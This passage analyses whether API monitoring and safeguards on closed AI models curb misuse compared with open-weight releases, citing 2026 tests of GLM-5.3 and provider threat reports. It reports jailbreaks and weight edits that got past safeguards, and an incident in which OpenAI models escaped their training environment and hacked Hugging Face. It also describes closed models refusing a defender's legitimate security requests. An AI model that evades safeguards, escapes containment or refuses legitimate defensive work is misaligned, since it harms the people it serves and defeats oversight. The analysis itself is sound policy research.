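This is less reassuring for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which Kapoor and colleagues had judged hard to defend against in their own paper a month earlier. Platforms can remove the images they find, but someone may already have seen or copied them.

The argument for relying on defenses downstream of the model is stronger for biological weapons, because an attacker needs materials and a laboratory as well as instructions. The Center for Democracy & Technology cited a 2023 meeting of senior biosecurity experts that produced six policy proposals, only one of which concerned safeguards on language models. The others included screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and improving laboratory safety. For phishing, the center expected defenders to use language models to filter messages written by other language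 models.

Hugging Face said that a hosting site can add warnings to a model, restrict who downloads it, or remove it. The company had acted against GPT-4chan, a model that produced harassing text, and against models that copied a person's voice or likeness without consent. It also argued that businesses may hesitate to withdraw a closed model they have built into a popular product.

Society can use these defences alongside monitoring. In the first case in the table, a filter that halved the average harm of each success would reduce what monitoring prevents from 60 to 30, but those 30 harms would be ones that the filter had missed. The argument is strongest where a downstream defence stops nearly everything, but the filings gave no figures for most kinds of misuse.

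### What monitoring costs ordinary users

The advocates also objected that monitoring puts the privacy of innocent users at risk. Hugging Face argued that the privacy risks of using these models come mainly from APIs that store users' data. It noted that Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, citing the lack of a legal basis for collecting that data. A hospital or company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to send its records to anyone.

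Garcia and colleagues quoted the writer Cory Doctorow, who argued that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones. The closest approximation, he said, is "a computer with spyware". Garcia and colleagues expected very strict requirements on AI systems to create similar problems for privacy and free speech.

False alarms are a particular problem when misuse is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of a provider's million users intend harm, and that a detector catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag almost 10,000 innocent people. The provider could have staff check each case before banning anyone, but those staff would then have to read thousands of private conversations.

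The Center for Democracy & Technology cited an open letter in which more than 300 researchers complained that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts and changed their terms to deter some kinds of testing. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group proposed a compromise called structured access, in which outsiders can study or fine-tune a model in a controlled setting while the developer keeps the weights. This would help researchers, but it wouldn't help users who want privacy from the developer.

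The last objection is that closed models concentrate power. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that if most people depend on a few closed models, a handful of companies will decide what knowledge and expression the technology allows. Providers can also use their ability to cut off criminals against competitors and critics. The Stanford HAI scholars added that burdens on open developers would concentrate economic power in the companies that sell closed models, although they doubted that open models would do much to reduce concentration among the makers of chips and other hardware.

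These drawbacks exist whatever the value of d or s, so they can justify open release even where monitoring prevents some harm. But they are hard to weigh against that harm, because an open-weight model protects a criminal's plans in the same way it protects a hospital's records.

### The NTIA's conclusion

NTIA's *Recommendations*, published in July 2024, found too little evidence on marginal risk to conclude either that restrictions on model weights were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. The Stanford scholars had told the agency something similar. The NTIA also agreed with the advocates that in many cases the most effective way to reduce risk would be downstream of the weights, through measures such as better phishing filters or controls on dangerous materials.

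But the NTIA wanted the government to collect the missing evidence on specific risks, set thresholds for each, and act if the marginal risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits. The government could, for example, allow the public to use certain models only through a hosted service, which would keep monitoring possible. The agency admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

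The report also introduced the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions work best during that period, because it may be impossible to remove the ability from circulation afterwards. Closed models therefore give early warning of what open ones will be able to do. The NTIA argued that banning releases immediately would cut off evidence it needed, but evidence from the release of a dangerous model would come too late to prevent that release.

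### The 2026 letter

Nvidia's joint letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24, 2026, had 25 original signers, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to base protections on demonstrated harms. The Trump administration was then debating how to respond to increasingly capable Chinese open-weight models.

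The signers acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control. They replied mainly that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models are not inherently safe because they can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In the letter, they did not discuss API monitoring directly or estimate how much misuse it stops.

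The list of signers grew quickly. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 companies and organisations as of August 3, including EleutherAI, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, had not signed. OpenAI and Google fit the pattern less well, because they signed even though they too offer mostly closed models. Like Withers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has objected that nobody can recall a model's weights after release.

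## Whether safeguards on closed models reduce misuse in practice

The filings of 2024 contained few measurements of how well safeguards work, and the 2026 letter added none. Most of the evidence since then concerns hacking, and much of it comes from tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that the staged release delayed the weights by only two weeks and that their licence is permissive.

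### How much misuse safeguards block

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried to get GLM-5.3 to help with simulated cyberattacks that it was supposed to refuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on.

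This is the most direct comparison available, but *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article for the hosting company Donweb, reports that the technique that worked every time required changing the model's weights. Outsiders can't do that to Claude, because they don't have its weights. The computing cost Anthropic about $4,400, and most attackers wouldn't have to pay even that, since several developers posted altered copies within days of the release. That part of the result confirms what both sides already accepted, that refusals can be removed once a model's weights are published. The 64% figure is more informative, because it comes from a technique that anyone could also try on a closed model.

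The simulation didn't run any code, so it measured whether the model would cooperate, not whether an attack would have worked. Anthropic, which sells access to Claude, also chose which attacks to try. Claude's resistance to a few simple techniques doesn't show how it would hold up against someone who spent weeks looking for a new one.

Some people get past the safeguards on closed models. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it described a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, that had attacked about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The company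 noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. Its 2026 report added the weapons and biology cases.

These reports can support either side of the argument. In each hacking case, the safeguards failed to stop someone whom monitoring later found. Monitoring came too late to protect the 17 organisations, but it may have protected others that the criminal would have targeted next.

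The reports can't show what share of misuse the providers catch. A provider that finds 40 operations has caught 80% of the total if there were 50, but only 1% if there were 4,000. A rising count could mean more misuse or better detection. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and they have reason to pick ones that make their investigators look good. A better estimate would start from attacks that victims or the police discovered on their own, then check how often the provider had already flagged the accounts involved.

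### Whether blocked users have substitutes

In February 2026, OpenAI described a case of substitution. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The user later asked for help editing a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. Musser's cost estimates would predict this for propaganda, where many other tools are good enough.

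Hacking was a harder case for open-model advocates because the best closed models used to be well ahead of open ones. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About four months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's level.

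One of Anthropic's comparisons used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working code to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. The previous open-weight model, GLM-5.2, never did.

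Government testers, who don't compete with Z.AI, reached similar conclusions. On September 17, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had found that model similar at cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

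Nor does the supply of substitutes depend on one company. CAISI found that Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, also outperformed GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

A lag of a few months can still matter. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% at building exploits, well behind the newer Claude Mythos 5 at 78.0%, according to Z.AI's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The gap also seems wider for long attacks than for single tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a February 2026 model on narrow tests, but only a November 2025 model on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's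 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Blocking a hacker from using an early-2026 closed model no longer achieves much if the hacker can run a large open-weight model. Blocking access to the newest closed models achieves more, but if recent trends continue, that benefit will last months rather than years.

OpenAI had examined substitution by testing its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained one version on biology problems with access to web browsing, and another on hacking challenges. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight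 models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier.

The study assumes that attackers will remove the safeguards, so it is a stricter test than one of the model as released. However, OpenAI wanted to release the model, and the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks. People could use o3 only through OpenAI, which could refuse requests, filter content and ban users. The relevant baseline is therefore the help an attacker would actually have got from o3, which could be much less than o3 was capable of giving. Comparing the model with existing open-weight models avoids this problem, but that baseline changes with each new open-weight release.

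It is also unclear how much AI models help novices with practical biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of the group that could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group that had only the internet. The difference was not significant. If AI gives beginners so little practical help, stopping them from using it prevents little harm, even when the safeguards work perfectly.

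But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial also used beginners and models from mid-2025, so the result doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

### Whether harm has followed

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and prominent supporter of open models, argued on October 6, 2026 that the release of GLM-5.3 had tested predictions of disaster if criminals got hold of a model like Mythos. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached that level, and that more than a month after its release there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April, though he would have expected more security incidents as an acceleration of the existing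 trend.

A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, including in GitLab and PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. Some people called it "Black October". On October 30, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he still largely stood by the claim, "but I'm nervous about it". He now expected an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains its software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability without exaggerating. He didn't conclude that GLM-5.3 had caused the October flaws, or that Z.AI should have kept it closed.

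Lambert used a test by the research group Epoch AI to explain why a dangerous ability may not lead to harm straight away. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to set up such a site, attract victims to it and profit from the files before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw. Lambert's point about timing is fair, but organised criminals do these things routinely. Blanco said that an expert at Anthropic had used GLM-5.3 to build a similar attack on a popular browser in one day, with less than an hour of human attention.

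The October flaws are weak evidence about open weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reports that several groups found the critical PHP flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and intended to distribute the fix before announcing the problem. The number of known flaws can therefore jump because defenders are finding them, although attackers can exploit each flaw until everybody has installed the fix.

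Better evidence of actual attacks came on November 24, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

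That finding weakens Lambert's early claim without confirming the predictions of disaster. It also means the low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave to vulnerability detection in 2024 is out of date. In June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* still reported that many of the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were not very good.

The rise began soon after Z.AI released GLM-5.3, but the timing doesn't prove that the model caused it. A victim usually sees the attacker's traffic and perhaps some of the code, neither of which reliably shows which model the attacker used. Attackers can use several models in one operation, or an altered copy under another name. No provider has a log if they ran the model on their own hardware, and if they bought resold access, the provider's log points to the reseller. Even when investigators identify the model, they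 still have to work out whether the attack would have happened without it.

Blanco also reports Lambert's observation that most publicly known AI-assisted attacks have been linked to closed models. That count is skewed in the same way as the cases listed in the 2024 filings.

Attackers buy stolen or disguised access to closed models even though the provider might cut them off, which suggests that they find open-weight models less capable or less convenient. Some may lack the hardware to run a large model, and the resold access may be cheap. Whatever the reason, closed models are still useful to attackers, so blocking their access has some value.

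### What safeguards cost defenders

Safeguards on closed models can also block legitimate use. When Hugging Face was dealing with a security incident in 2026, closed models refused its requests for help, so it turned to GLM-5.2, which it could run itself. The incident was probably the one described in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, in which OpenAI models escaped from their training environment, broke into OpenAI's systems and eventually hacked Hugging Face.

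As in the buffer-overflow test, defenders and attackers can ask a model the same questions. We can't tell from one incident how often closed models wrongly refuse defenders. But a wrongful refusal does the most harm in an emergency, and an attacker with an open-weight model doesn't face the same delay.

The obstacle in this case was refusal, and monitoring could make refusals less necessary. A provider that knows who its customers are, and can investigate them afterwards, can safely answer more of their questions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. This suits a large company that registers in advance better than a small one that has never applied and discovers an intruder outside working hours.

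Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who has worked on AI security at Meta, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that companies should make their best cyber models widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response. He thinks defenders would gain most because attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on models "where they'll be monitored and blocked by dedicated teams".

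If that is right, much of monitoring's value could come from deterrence, which the simple calculation based on blocking and substitution left out. The people deterred never show up in the logs, and Saxe gives no figures for deterrence. The threat reports show that monitoring does not deter everyone, since even a group that Anthropic considered state-sponsored, which presumably had alternatives, chose to use Claude.

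Deterrence also pushes attackers toward other models. Saxe acknowledges that open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, and that attackers can make them more useful than closed ones by removing their safety training and fine-tuning them for hacking. In another essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that privately run AI agents could transform criminal hacking by helping with many stages of an attack.

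Saxe nevertheless wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, for reasons that have little to do with whether monitoring works. Saxe argues that much of the world will run open-weight models anyway, and that if the best ones are Chinese, models under Beijing's indirect control will be executing commands on servers throughout the democracies. Saxe considers that a much greater danger than the extra help these models would give attackers, and regards attempts to stop the spread of these capabilities as hopeless. A commentary in Lawfare similarly calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

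The supply-chain argument is a reason for governments to want a trustworthy alternative to Chinese models, but it doesn't establish how capable that alternative has to be. An open American model that matched GLM-5.3 would give attackers little they can't already download, while one that matched the newest closed models would end the few months in which monitoring still keeps the best tools from attackers.
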